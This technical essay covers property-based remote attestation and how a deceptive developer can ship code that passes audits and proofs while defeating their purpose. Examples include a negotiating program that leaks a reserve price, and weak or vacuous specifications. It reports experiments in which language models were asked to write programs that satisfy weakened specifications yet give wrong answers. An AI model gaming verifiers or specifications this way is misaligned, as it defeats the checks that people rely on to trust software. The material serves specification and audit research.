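# Programs that satisfy an attested property while defeating its purpose

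## How a program's properties are attested

In remote attestation, one computer gives another evidence of the software it is running. A bank's server can require this evidence before accepting a transaction, and a clinic's server can require it before releasing patient records. The evidence usually identifies the exact program. In property-based attestation, it instead certifies a property of the program's behaviour, such as never writing users' data to disk, so the program itself can stay private.

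The relying party uses the attestation evidence to decide whether to deal with the counterpart, which supplies the program and may have written it to deceive. The counterpart can write a program that has the required property and still does the harm the relying party meant the property to rule out, so it need not forge anything or lie about what it runs. Whether such a program succeeds depends on exactly what the evidence establishes.

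### Measurements and signed reports

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, provides the standard vocabulary. The attester is the machine under examination, and it produces the evidence. A verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and passes the result to the relying party, which applies its own policy. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence, and a reference value provider, usually the software vendor, tells the verifier what values to expect. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and a relying party may well do its own verifying.

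The hardware is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs statements about what it runs. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. All three are meant to prevent the operating system outside and the cloud company that owns the computer from reading or altering what is inside.

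When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic digest of the code and data loaded into it. A digest is a short string that a fixed function derives from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest. The program inside can then request a report from the hardware. The report contains the measurement, the configuration and a short message supplied by the program. The hardware signs the report with the chip's own key, which the chip maker has certified. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the measurement with the reference value.

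The program usually puts a public key in the short message, so that the relying party can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that without some such shared secret, a machine could attest with one program and then communicate using another. The message can also hold the result of a computation, and the newer property certificates depend on this.

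### What a digest leaves open

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, considers a user who wants to discuss an illness with a chat service built on a language model, without the operator keeping the conversation. Attestation establishes which program will receive the conversation, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that program. The digest doesn't help with that decision, because it only identifies the program and contains no information about how it behaves.

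In principle, the user could download the source code with all its dependencies, read it for backdoors, compile it and compare the digests. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues think this can't work in general, because reviewers overlook critical flaws for years and cloud services often change every week. Even compiling the code and comparing digests usually fails. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE deployments and found that 88 lacked either published source code or a reference value, so there was nothing to compare. They reproduced the measurements of ten of the other 27, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished details. They therefore could not trace the measurement back to source for 91% of the deployments. One of these was the SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts. Its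 source is public, but the developers embed a secret in the production build, so outsiders can't confirm that the platform runs the published code.

With proprietary software, the vendor supplies only a reference value, so the verifier can learn from a match only that the machine is running whatever the vendor intended it to run.

Two 2004 papers proposed attesting a platform's behaviour instead of its exact configuration. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble objected to attesting configurations partly on commercial grounds. A film distributor that could see exact configurations could refuse to serve anyone on Linux. A routine patch would change the digest and lock owners out of data they had encrypted to the old configuration. The evidence also gave an attacker a precise description of the target. They argued that the distributor really cares whether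 the platform has certain properties, where a property describes "an aspect of the behavior of that platform with respect to certain requirements". Their examples range from strict separation between processes to built-in compliance with privacy law. They left out of scope how to establish that a platform has such a property, and they doubted that doing so was practical at the time because content providers could not even state their demands formally.

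Haldar and colleagues took an approach based on programming languages. They kept the digest for the lower layers, up to and including a virtual machine of the kind that runs Java programs, and had that trusted virtual machine observe or analyse whatever ran on top of it. The relying party could send its own checking code. In their prototype, for a file-sharing network modelled on Gnutella, the checker watched outgoing messages to confirm that a peer announcing itself gave its own network address and that a file it offered existed on its disk. A junk file with the right name would pass. The checks added no measurable delay, with 5,000 exchanges taking about ten seconds with or without them. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware available, so their chain of certificates started from the operating system.

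### Three sources for a property claim

The oldest answer to the question that Sadeghi and Stüble left open is a certifier, a trusted third party that evaluates a configuration and signs a statement pairing its digest with a property. The attester then shows that its own measurement matches the one in the certificate, and suitable cryptography lets it do so without revealing which certified configuration it has. Both sides have to trust the certifier completely, and someone has to withdraw the certificate if a bug is found that undermines the property. The evidence is also limited, as Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*, because the signature proves that the certifier signed the statement but not that it inspected anything.

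A machine-checked proof removes the need for a certifier. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes such a scheme, called proof-carrying code. An operating system kernel publishes a safety policy, and a stranger who wants it to run a binary attaches a formal proof that the binary obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof before running the code. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, leaving the recipient the easier task of checking it. The proof is about the machine code, so it doesn't matter who compiled it or how. The proof guarantees only what the policy specifies, and only if the checker has no errors. The recipient must also have the binary, which a vendor with trade secrets will be reluctant to provide.

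The remaining source is a measured tool, an ordinary checking program that runs inside a TEE and reports what it found. *Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form. Both parties agree on a program that takes a public statement and some private data, tests whether the data support the statement, and requests an attestation report only if they do. In the paper's example, a woman who wants to rent a sailboat has to show that she is over thirty, licensed and solvent, without disclosing her papers. The boat's owner sees only the report. To rely on it, the owner must confirm that genuine hardware signed it, that it concerns the right statement, and that the program with that measurement correctly implements the test. The hardware cannot help confirm that the program is correct, so someone has to read it.

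### The Attestable Audit design

Imamura's design, presented in October 2026, applies the measured tool to software whose vendor refuses to show the source. Most audit tools work on source code, but the measurement of a running program is a digest of the compiled binary. Imamura links the source to the binary with two certificates that contain the same digest of the source.

The build certificate comes from Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*. A public machine image boots inside a TEE, fetches the source, records its digest before anything else happens, and then compiles it in a sandbox, since build scripts may themselves be hostile. The hardware signs a report that ties the image, the source digest and the finished binary together. The builds took about 14% longer than ordinary ones, plus 42 seconds to start. Write $S$ for the source code, $h_X$ for the digest of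 anything $X$, $\mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Bld}}$ for the build configuration and $m_B$ for the measurement of the resulting binary $B$. In Imamura's version the certificate then covers

$$d_{\mathrm{Bld}} = (h_S,\; h_{\mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Bld}}},\; m_B).$$

The audit certificate is the new part. An auditor program in a TEE receives the same source and build configuration, both private, and a public audit configuration $\mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Aud}}$: the rule set of a code scanner, say, or the time budget of a fuzzer (a tool that bombards a program with odd inputs), or the axioms and goals of a formal proof. It can also take private auxiliary material $\mathit{Aux}$, such as the proof itself. It runs the tools and has the hardware sign a report covering

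$$d_{\mathrm{Aud}} = (h_S,\; h_{\mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Bld}}},\; h_{\mathit{Aux}},\; \mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Aud}},\; \mathit{Verdict}).$$

In both cases a digest of the whole tuple goes into the message slot of the signed report. The protocol then has seven steps.

1. The developer runs the source through the builder and the auditor, and keeps the binary and the two certificates.
2. The developer installs the binary on the machine that will deal with the relying party.
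3. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The machine attests in the ordinary way, which gives the verifier the measurement $m$ of the running program.
5. The verifier works out what the builder's own measurement should be from the builder's public release, and checks that genuine hardware running that builder issued the build certificate.
6. The verifier does the same for the auditor and the audit certificate.
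7. The verifier checks that both certificates contain the same $h_S$ and the same $h_{\mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Bld}}}$, and that $m_B = m$.

Each equality in the last step blocks a substitution. Without a common source digest, a developer could have the auditor examine a harmless program and the builder compile another. Without a common build configuration, the developer could have the code audited under one set of compiler options and ship it compiled under another. If $m_B$ did not have to equal $m$, the machine could be running any program. When all three equalities hold, the verifier knows that the running program came from the source the auditor examined, without having seen the source or the binary.

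The scheme shifts trust to the builder and the auditor, so both must be open to inspection. They belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. A doctored compiler inside the builder could insert behaviour that appears nowhere in the source, and every check in the seven steps would still succeed. Only someone who examines the builder's public release can catch that. *Kettle* (2026) describes a later system of attested builds. For this reason, its developers build each release of the builder reproducibly, so that others can recompute its measurement.

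A developer obtains the certificates once and can reuse them for any number of deployments, until the chip maker revokes the hardware or firmware version they depend on. The artifact can also be something other than source code, such as the weights of a proprietary language model, which the auditor could score on a test of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the model's input).

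Most of the design has not yet been implemented. Imamura's proof of concept runs Bandit, an off-the-shelf security scanner for Python, inside SGX and produces a signed report that ties the findings to the digest of the scanned script. It generates audit certificates but not build certificates, and it has no verifier to chain the two.

### A malicious developer

Standard attestation trusts the vendor who supplies the reference values. Imamura drops that assumption and treats the developer as the adversary, who may present forged, stale or mismatched certificates, reference values and code. The design must guarantee that if the verifier accepts, the running program's source produced the stated verdicts under the stated configuration. It must also protect the developer from a verifier who follows the protocol but wants to learn the code.

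The design does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side channels, which are unintended routes, such as timing, by which a program leaks information. According to Imamura, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that equipment costing under a thousand dollars is enough to extract the signing keys and forge reports. But a counterpart whose program truly has the property sends authentic evidence and does not need to forge it.

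Imamura also takes the quality of the audit tools as given and leaves the relying party to decide, under its own policy, how much a verdict is worth. This exclusion is the one that matters when the counterpart is deceptive, because the malicious developer in the threat model also wrote $S$. Since the auditor and its configuration are public, the developer can run the same tools privately and rewrite the program until they flag nothing. The developer can also show only the favourable audits. Neither tactic breaks the protocol, since the final certificate is genuine and its verdict is true.

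How much that truth is worth depends on the tool. A clean result from Bandit means that none of its rules matched the script. A clean fuzzing campaign means that no failure turned up within the inputs and time allowed. A proof checker can deliver far more, a theorem about every possible run, but the theorem holds relative to a specification, the formal text of the property, and to the assumptions listed with it. In the case of the chat service, the auditor might run an analysis that looks for any path from the conversation to a list of named outputs, and find none. The attested property is then that this analysis found no path to those outputs. The user's purpose was that nobody else should learn about the illness, and that purpose is nowhere among the inputs to the computation that the hardware signed:

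$$\mathrm{Audit}(S,\; \mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Bld}},\; \mathit{Conf}_{\mathrm{Aud}},\; \mathit{Aux}) = \mathit{Verdict}.$$

Read literally, a valid certificate means that this checker, given this configuration, returned this verdict on this code.

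## The gap between a property and its purpose

A relying party that accepts such a verdict learns only that the counterpart's program belongs to a certain set, not which program it is. Let $L$ (for the letter) be the set of programs that have the attested property, and let $G$ be the set of programs that serve the relying party's purpose. The certificate places the counterpart's program in $L$, but the relying party wants it to be in $G$.

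If every program in $L$ were also in $G$, the certificate would be all the relying party needed. A counterpart can defeat the property when at least one program lies in $L$ but outside $G$. Whether it will do so depends on money. Suppose that finding such a program costs $c$, that each use of it brings in $g$, and that the counterpart expects to use it $n$ times. If it cares only about profit, it will defeat the property when

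$$L \setminus G \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad c < n\,g.$$

The number of uses matters because a program doesn't wear out. The certificates in Imamura's design are also reusable, so the counterpart needs only one search and one audit.

### A negotiating program with a secret

Suppose a buyer wants a used van and will pay at most £10,000, her reserve price. A vendor offers a program that bargains with sellers for her and runs in a TEE on the vendor's machine. She has to tell the program her reserve price, but a seller who learned it would hold out for that amount. The vendor therefore attests that the program never sends the reserve price to anyone but the buyer. Suppose too that the proof is sound and the property is true.

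The property is worth having because it excludes a program that simply forwards the reserve price to the seller. But a vendor who has a private arrangement with the seller can write the program to open every negotiation at exactly 80% of the reserve price. A seller who receives an offer of £8,000 then multiplies it by 1.25 to get the buyer's limit of £10,000. An even simpler program accepts the first price at or below the reserve. The seller starts at £12,000 and comes down £100 at a time until the program agrees, at £10,000. Neither program sends the seller the reserve price itself. If an honest program would have settled at £9,000, the buyer has lost £1,000, which the vendor and the seller can share, and $c$ is perhaps an afternoon's work.

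The buyer could demand that nothing the seller receives depend on her reserve price (an information-flow property), but this would also exclude every program that can bargain, since an honest negotiator has to refuse prices above the reserve. She wants, roughly, to pay no more than she would have paid a seller who didn't know her reserve price. That is hard to write as a formula because it refers to a negotiation that never takes place.

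### What it costs to find such a program

People who write specifications look for the same gap so they can close it. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, uses the term "completeness witness" for a program that meets the written specification but gets the task wrong. In the notation above, such a program is in $L \setminus G$.

Agrawal's experiment gives some idea of how easily language models can produce programs that satisfy a property while defeating its purpose. It used 12 small programming tasks with specifications for Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Agrawal removed one requirement on the result from each specification, then asked language models for a program that met the remaining requirements but violated the task. A program counted only if it passed the weakened specification, failed the restored one, compiled and ran, and gave a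 wrong answer on at least one official test case. With three calls to a model per attempt, 85 of 144 attempts (59%) succeeded, and 26% of attempts succeeded on the first call. Success rates for the four model families ranged from 50% to 69%.

The conditions were easy because Agrawal had just made the hole in each specification and knew it was there, and because each program was a single expression. The result therefore bears on how cheaply someone can exploit a gap, not on how often real specifications have one. Still, three calls to a language model cost very little compared with £1,000 a deal.

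According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), verification pipelines establish that a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what was intended. *SpecRL* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with the requirement "ensures true" in the verification language Dafny. Every program satisfies this requirement, so $L$ contains every program.

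*SpecRL* presents a method for training models to write tighter specifications. It treats a specification as complete if it permits no behaviour that the program can't produce. That standard catches "ensures true", but it compares the specification with the program and not with anyone's intentions. If the counterpart wrote the program, a specification can be perfectly tight and describe a malicious program exactly. (A buyer who read it would at least see the 80% rule, so a dishonest vendor has reason to prefer a vaguer one.)

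### Honest error and deliberate choice

Most experience of how often verified or audited software fails comes from suppliers who were trying to serve the purpose and sometimes missed. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution over the programs that honest suppliers write. The chance that an honest program with the property fails its purpose is then

$$\frac{\mu(L \setminus G)}{\mu(L)}.$$

If one in 10,000 programs in $L$ is harmful, a buyer dealing with an honest vendor can reasonably ignore the risk. The figure has almost no bearing on a dishonest vendor, which searches $L$ for the program that benefits it most rather than drawing one at random. As long as the vendor can recognise the harmful program, the 9,999 harmless ones matter only if they make the search difficult.

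Anderson and Needham drew this distinction for cryptographic protocols in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). They contrasted what they called Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, with Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001), Schneier added that the adversary does this again and again. The $n$ in the inequality represents this repetition.

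Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that let its cash machines work offline overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked that the PIN the customer typed matched it. The check was meant to show that the person at the machine owned the account, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and passed the check. Wear and tear would practically never turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact, so years of honest use would not have revealed the problem. Anderson and Needham also describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected the value encoded in each token but not the tariff code. A fraudster could therefore produce tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per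 kilowatt-hour, which would keep a meter running almost for ever.

The value of test evidence therefore depends on the supplier. A thousand trouble-free trial negotiations are good evidence that an honest supplier's program has no common bug, but they are nearly worthless if the supplier is malicious, because the program can behave well in all of them and open at 80% only when it meets the vendor's friend.

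Honest development also tends to move programs into $G$, because developers test their work and fix what fails. Agrawal saw something like this even with models instructed to write wrong programs. Their success rate fell from 59% to 27% when each new call included results from the compiler, the verifier and some of the tests. With the same format but blank results it was 49%, so most of the drop came from the content of the feedback. The effect did not reappear in the available trials with Dafny and Lean, so it may be specific to Verus. In any case, a dishonest vendor can read the test results and leave the fault in place.

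However, an honest supplier's errors are rare only if it knows the purpose. Agrawal also had a model implement the weakened specifications of 16 tasks, this time without asking it to get anything wrong. Of 48 programs, 42 passed the weakened specification, but only 14 passed when the missing requirement was restored. When the model was given the full specification, 44 passed. A supplier that works only from the text of the property can produce programs outside $G$ most of the time without any bad intent.

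### How far a pass should change the buyer's mind

Suppose that 10% of vendors are malicious and that honest programs pass the check 95% of the time. The other 5% fail because an automated prover gives up on them, say, or a scanner raises a false alarm. If $m$ is the share of malicious vendors, $h$ the pass rate of honest programs and $q$ the pass rate of malicious ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{m\,q}{m\,q + (1-m)\,h}.$$

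In a hypothetical market of 1,000 vendors, 900 are honest, and 855 of those pass. If half of the 100 malicious vendors can write a program that satisfies the property, 50 of them also pass, and the chance that a vendor with a certificate is malicious is 50 in 905, or 5.5%. If all 100 can, the chance is 100 in 955, or 10.5%, which is higher than the 10% chance before the buyer saw the certificate.

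| Malicious programs that pass | Chance of malice after a pass | Chance of malice after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 69% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 10.5% | 0% |

The last row is correct, even though a pass there makes a vendor more likely to be malicious. When every malicious vendor can pass, only honest ones fail, so a pass rules out only those 45 honest vendors. The effect reverses at $q = h$. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derived the general rule for website seals: a certificate should raise trust only if trustworthy parties get it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

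Edelman then found that the privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, failed this test. He used automated safety ratings for about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. In terms of the rule, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

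Lax checking is part of the explanation, since TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. But the rules also left out much of what visitors cared about, and set no limit on the volume of email, for instance. One certified site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies, and a test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements can be true without affecting the comparison, because a site can make every required change and still do things the rules don't cover.

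A competing seal programme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the advantage over uncertified ones could be chance. Its reviews were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed to new applicants.

Vendors choose whether to seek an attestation, just as websites choose whether to apply for a seal. The rates $h$ and $q$ therefore have to include that choice, and a dishonest vendor may want the certificate more than an honest one with a good reputation does. Even with the same checking tool, $q$ rises as knowledge of a workable program spreads. It also rises with $g$, because a larger gain justifies a longer search for such a program. The same certificate is therefore weaker evidence in a £10 million purchase than in the sale of a van, which affects how much the buyer should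 stake on it.

### Safety, liveness and the program that does nothing

The reserve-price property specifies one thing the program must never do. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard account of what such a property can and can't require. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

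A safety property rules out some bad thing. Write $S^\omega$ for the infinite sequences of states, $S^*$ for the finite ones, and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of the execution $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\;\; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words, whenever an execution violates the property, there is an identifiable point after which nothing can put it right. Once the program has sent the reserve price to the seller, no later message can undo it. A liveness property requires some good thing to happen eventually:

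$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\;\, \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Here no finite history is beyond repair, because the good thing can always still come.

It follows from the first definition that a safety property can never require that something eventually happen. A program that does nothing therefore meets every safety property that permits inaction. A negotiating program that ignores all messages keeps the reserve price perfectly secret, and if a rival bidder is paying the vendor, its silence is exactly the harm the buyer should fear. Much the same is true of partial correctness, the guarantee that if a program finishes, its answer is right. A program that runs for ever satisfies it whatever the right answer is. (Some safety properties do exclude a standstill. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock, where processes block one another, among them.)

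The remedy is to require both a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense, is the intersection of one of each. For any property $P$, let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let $Q$ be everything except the executions that are in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. The intersection of $\bar{P}$ and $Q$ is exactly $P$. To see that $Q$ is a liveness property, suppose some finite history had no continuation in $Q$. All its continuations would then lie in $\bar{P}$ but outside $P$. Removing them from $\bar{P}$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, which is impossible because $\bar{P}$ is the smallest. For example, total correctness is the intersection of partial correctness, a safety property, and termination, a liveness property.

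The buyer could also require that the program eventually make an offer, which is a liveness property. A dishonest vendor can satisfy this by making the offer after a year. Liveness has no deadline, so the buyer can never observe a violation, however long she waits. She does better to require an offer within an hour. This is again a safety property, since there is a definite moment when the hour runs out, but a silent program fails it. The vendor can still satisfy it with a useless offer of £1.

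### Purposes that nobody agreed on

The buyer never wrote $G$ down, and the vendor never agreed to it. *Proving Security Protocols Correct* notes the same difficulty with security protocols, where people seldom specify the goals in detail and so can't be certain what counts as a flaw. Both parties can read the text of a property, but its purpose could mean what the relying party privately wanted, what it told the counterpart, or what anyone in the trade would take the property to be for.

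The buyer's private purpose can differ from the one the vendor understood. She may privately hope to get the van for £7,000, and if the program bargains honestly but badly, she will be disappointed but not cheated. But any vendor knows why a buyer wants her reserve price kept from the seller. She should use her private purpose to decide whether to deal, because she bears the loss whatever the vendor understood. To accuse the vendor of cheating, she needs to show that the program defeated a purpose the vendor knew about or promised to serve.

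The vendor could reply that it delivered the property it offered, and that a buyer who wanted more should have said so, because an unstated purpose isn't binding. Two American rulings on cryptocurrency come close to this view. One concerns Avraham Eisenberg, who manipulated prices on the lending platform Mango Markets and withdrew more than $100 million. In 2025 a federal judge overturned his conviction for wire fraud, partly because the case was brought in the wrong district. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge also found too little evidence of a false statement, since the platform had "no rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing".

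In the second case, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. They used a flaw in intermediary software to see trades that were supposed to be private, then substituted their own. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports her view that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not in itself fraud, and that other people's expectations about how a system works are not promises by the defendants. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, a German news report on the ruling, she accepted that the brothers might have defeated the software's purpose. But the software had never checked the faulty parts of their signature, so the fault could not have influenced what it did. A vendor could make the same argument about any requirement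 that the attested property leaves out.

The rulings support the objection less than they seem to. Both concern a single criminal statute, which requires a material false statement. The law firm WeirFoulds stresses that the Eisenberg court did not hold that people may do whatever the code permits. Judge Clarke contrasted Ethereum with regulated markets, where rules forbid traders from placing orders they intend to cancel. Steptoe thinks clearer rules or binding terms might have brought the brothers' conduct closer to fraud. The objection is also irrelevant to the buyer's decision beforehand, since she loses her £1,000 whether or not the vendor acted unlawfully.

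The objection does give her a reason to state the purpose. She can have the vendor promise in the contract that the program will not help the seller discover her reserve price by any means. That promise is too vague for a proof checker to use, but a court could use it, so she would have a claim if she ever found out about the 80% rule. The program that follows the rule would still pass the check.

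## Specifications that leave out a requirement

A vendor's program can open at 80% of the reserve price even when the hardware and checker work correctly, the proof is valid and the certificate is true, because the specification requires less than the buyer wanted. A specification can fall short by omitting a requirement, using a term that covers less than the reader assumes, or setting conditions that never apply.

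### Missing requirements

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, give the example of a sorting program. A newcomer to verification might require only that the numbers in the result never decrease. This program meets the requirement:

```
sort(list)
    ensures: no number in the result is larger than the next
    return []
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. So does a program that returns 1, 42, 100 when given 1, 6, 7, 2, because the specification doesn't relate the output to the input. A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, including repeats.

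Experts leave similar gaps. Goldweber and colleagues examined six real systems verified in Dafny and found ten specification errors, at least one in each system. In Amazon's library for encrypting data, the specification of the main encryption function allowed a program that returned a single zero byte whatever the message. In daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, the specification allowed a server that answered every write with an error, a gap the developers already knew about. The specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, didn't require each request to take effect exactly once.

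The encryption library appeared to work correctly, so Goldweber and colleagues had to confirm the gap in its specification by writing a bad version and showing that it still verified. The developers had written a good program although the specification did not require one, and a dishonest supplier could have shipped the bad version with an equally valid proof.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define how much freedom a specification leaves. A specification $S$ consists of a precondition $P$, which the input must meet for the guarantee to apply, and a postcondition $Q$, which relates the output to the input. The outputs it permits for an input $x$ are

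$$A_S(x) = \{\,y : Q(x,y)\,\}.$$

The specification is strong if some input meets $P$ and $A_S(x)$ contains exactly one output for every input $x$ that does. It is weak if $A_S(x)$ contains more than one output for some such input. Of 3,910 specifications from two collections of programming exercises, 3,323 (85%) were weak. The share is high partly because the makers of the larger collection had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification for each exercise. But some specifications that were meant to be strong were weak too. One program was supposed to compute the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given height. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the right answer is 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

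The collection labelled that specification strong. In its single-method files, where the label can only refer to one specification, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. A language model produced those labels, but people labelled the smaller collection of 218 and made the same mistake with 19 weak specifications.

A property such as keeping the reserve price secret has to be weak in this sense, however, because there are many acceptable ways to bargain. A strong specification would fix every message the program sends in every situation, so publishing it would reveal the bargaining strategy that the vendor wants to keep private. Property-based attestation therefore depends on weak specifications, and the buyer needs to work out whether any of the outputs they permit would harm her.

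### Terms that cover less than they seem to

Suppose the vendor formalises "never sends the reserve price" by requiring that no message equal the reserve price. It could then write:

```
negotiate(seller, reserve)
    ensures: no message to the seller equals reserve
    send(seller, reserve - 1)
```

The seller receives 9,999, adds one and learns the buyer's limit. The formula has only one meaning, and the checker applies it exactly. But the English summary is ambiguous, and the buyer takes "sends the reserve price" to cover any message that reveals the number.

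If she also forbids the reserve price minus one, the vendor can subtract two. If she forbids every number within £100 of the reserve, the vendor can subtract £101, and an honest program can no longer make a final offer of £9,950. The vendor can get around each patch of this kind by changing one constant, while the honest program loses offers it may need to make.

The word "delete" can suggest more than a specification requires. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) verifies linked lists, in which each record points to its neighbours. Its specification defines which records remain in the list after a deletion but, to keep the proofs manageable, does not model how the program recovers memory. A program could therefore unlink a patient's record, leave it intact in memory and still satisfy the specification. A clinic that had read only a summary saying that the program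 deletes records on request would probably expect the data to be erased.

### Conditions that never apply

A property of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A vendor can use this to satisfy a sensible-looking requirement without doing anything:

```
verified(seller)
    return false

reply(seller, reserve)
    ensures: if verified(seller), the reply does not reveal reserve
    return reserve
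```

The program sends the reserve price to everyone. The proof is still valid because the property holds vacuously when no seller ever counts as verified. A buyer who reads only the "ensures" line cannot detect this. She needs the definition of every term the property uses, and if the vendor keeps the definition of `verified` private along with the rest of the code, she learns nothing from the property.

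According to Goldweber and colleagues, the cryptocurrency firm Notional Finance discovered in January 2022 that a verified contract it had deployed allowed double spending. Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof succeeded despite the bug, and manual inspection had missed it.

A program consisting only of `while true: do nothing` also vacuously satisfies any claim of partial correctness. Dafny rules this out for the methods Silva and colleagues studied, because it accepts them only if it can prove that they terminate whenever the precondition holds. A relying party that uses another checker should find out whether it also requires proof of termination.

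A condition can also be possible but too narrow. QBFT is a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some of them are malicious. Its specification models what malicious computers can do. The model let them copy other computers' signatures from some kinds of message but not from others, a limit that real attackers have no reason to respect. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this limit, the safety proof failed and they could construct a safety violation. The violation also relied on an opposite mistake in the model, which let malicious computers use signatures they had never received. The original proof had passed because the two errors cancelled out.

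### How readily models exploit a gap

Agrawal made gaps in 12 Verus specifications, all by leaving out requirements. In seven tasks, he removed everything the specification required of the output. In the other five, he left one meaningful requirement. One of those five tasks was to find the first year after a given year that has no repeated digits. Without the requirement that it be the first such year, a program can return 9876 every time, even for 1987, where the right answer is 2013.

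Without corrective feedback, the models succeeded about as often when a requirement remained (35 of 60 attempts) as when none did (50 of 84), even though a program with no requirements to meet can return a constant such as `true`.

A program counted as a completeness witness only if it failed the restored specification and also gave a wrong answer on an official test case. The wrong answer shows that the program is incorrect, whereas a failed proof doesn't, because the verifier may be unable to find a proof for a correct program.

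Corrective feedback from the compiler, the verifier and the tests cut successes from 85 of 144 to 39, with declines in all four model families and on 11 of the 12 tasks. The prompts still asked for a program that violated the task, but the models seem to have treated the feedback as they would in ordinary programming, as a guide to what to fix. Malformed output explains a little of the difference. When Agrawal repaired the syntax automatically, the counts rose to 91 without feedback and 52 with it.

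An auditor who uses a model to look for gaps should therefore save any witness before showing the model test results.

The feedback effect did not reappear in the Dafny trials. Most models succeeded almost every time, so feedback could make little difference. The one model with some room to improve did slightly better with feedback (23 of 24 attempts) than without it (21). Results in Lean were also slightly better with feedback, with 14 successes in 48 attempts, against 12 without.

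Agrawal planted the gaps, told the models about them, and provided eight examples of wrong programs for each task. The tasks were short contest problems, without concurrency or stored state. The ten errors in real systems are better evidence that serious specifications have gaps.

### Ways to find a weak specification

Some checks need only the text of the specification. Goldweber and colleagues wrote a tool that raises a serious alarm if the postconditions never mention the input or don't constrain the output, and a mild one if they constrain only part of the output. The faulty sorting specification triggers the serious alarm. The tool helped find five of the ten errors, but four of them raised only mild alarms that someone had to investigate. It would raise no serious alarm about the rule that no message may equal the reserve price, because that rule mentions both the input and the output.

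They also recommend testing a specification with concrete cases. The buyer picks an outcome she thinks the specification should forbid, such as a message of 9,999 when her reserve is 10,000, and has the verifier try to prove that the specification rejects it. If that fails, she has the verifier try to prove that the specification accepts it, and a successful proof is conclusive evidence of a gap. This method suits a relying party because it needs no access to the program and draws on her own knowledge of the purpose. But it covers only the cases she thinks of, and the vendor will look for others.

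#### Vacuity checking

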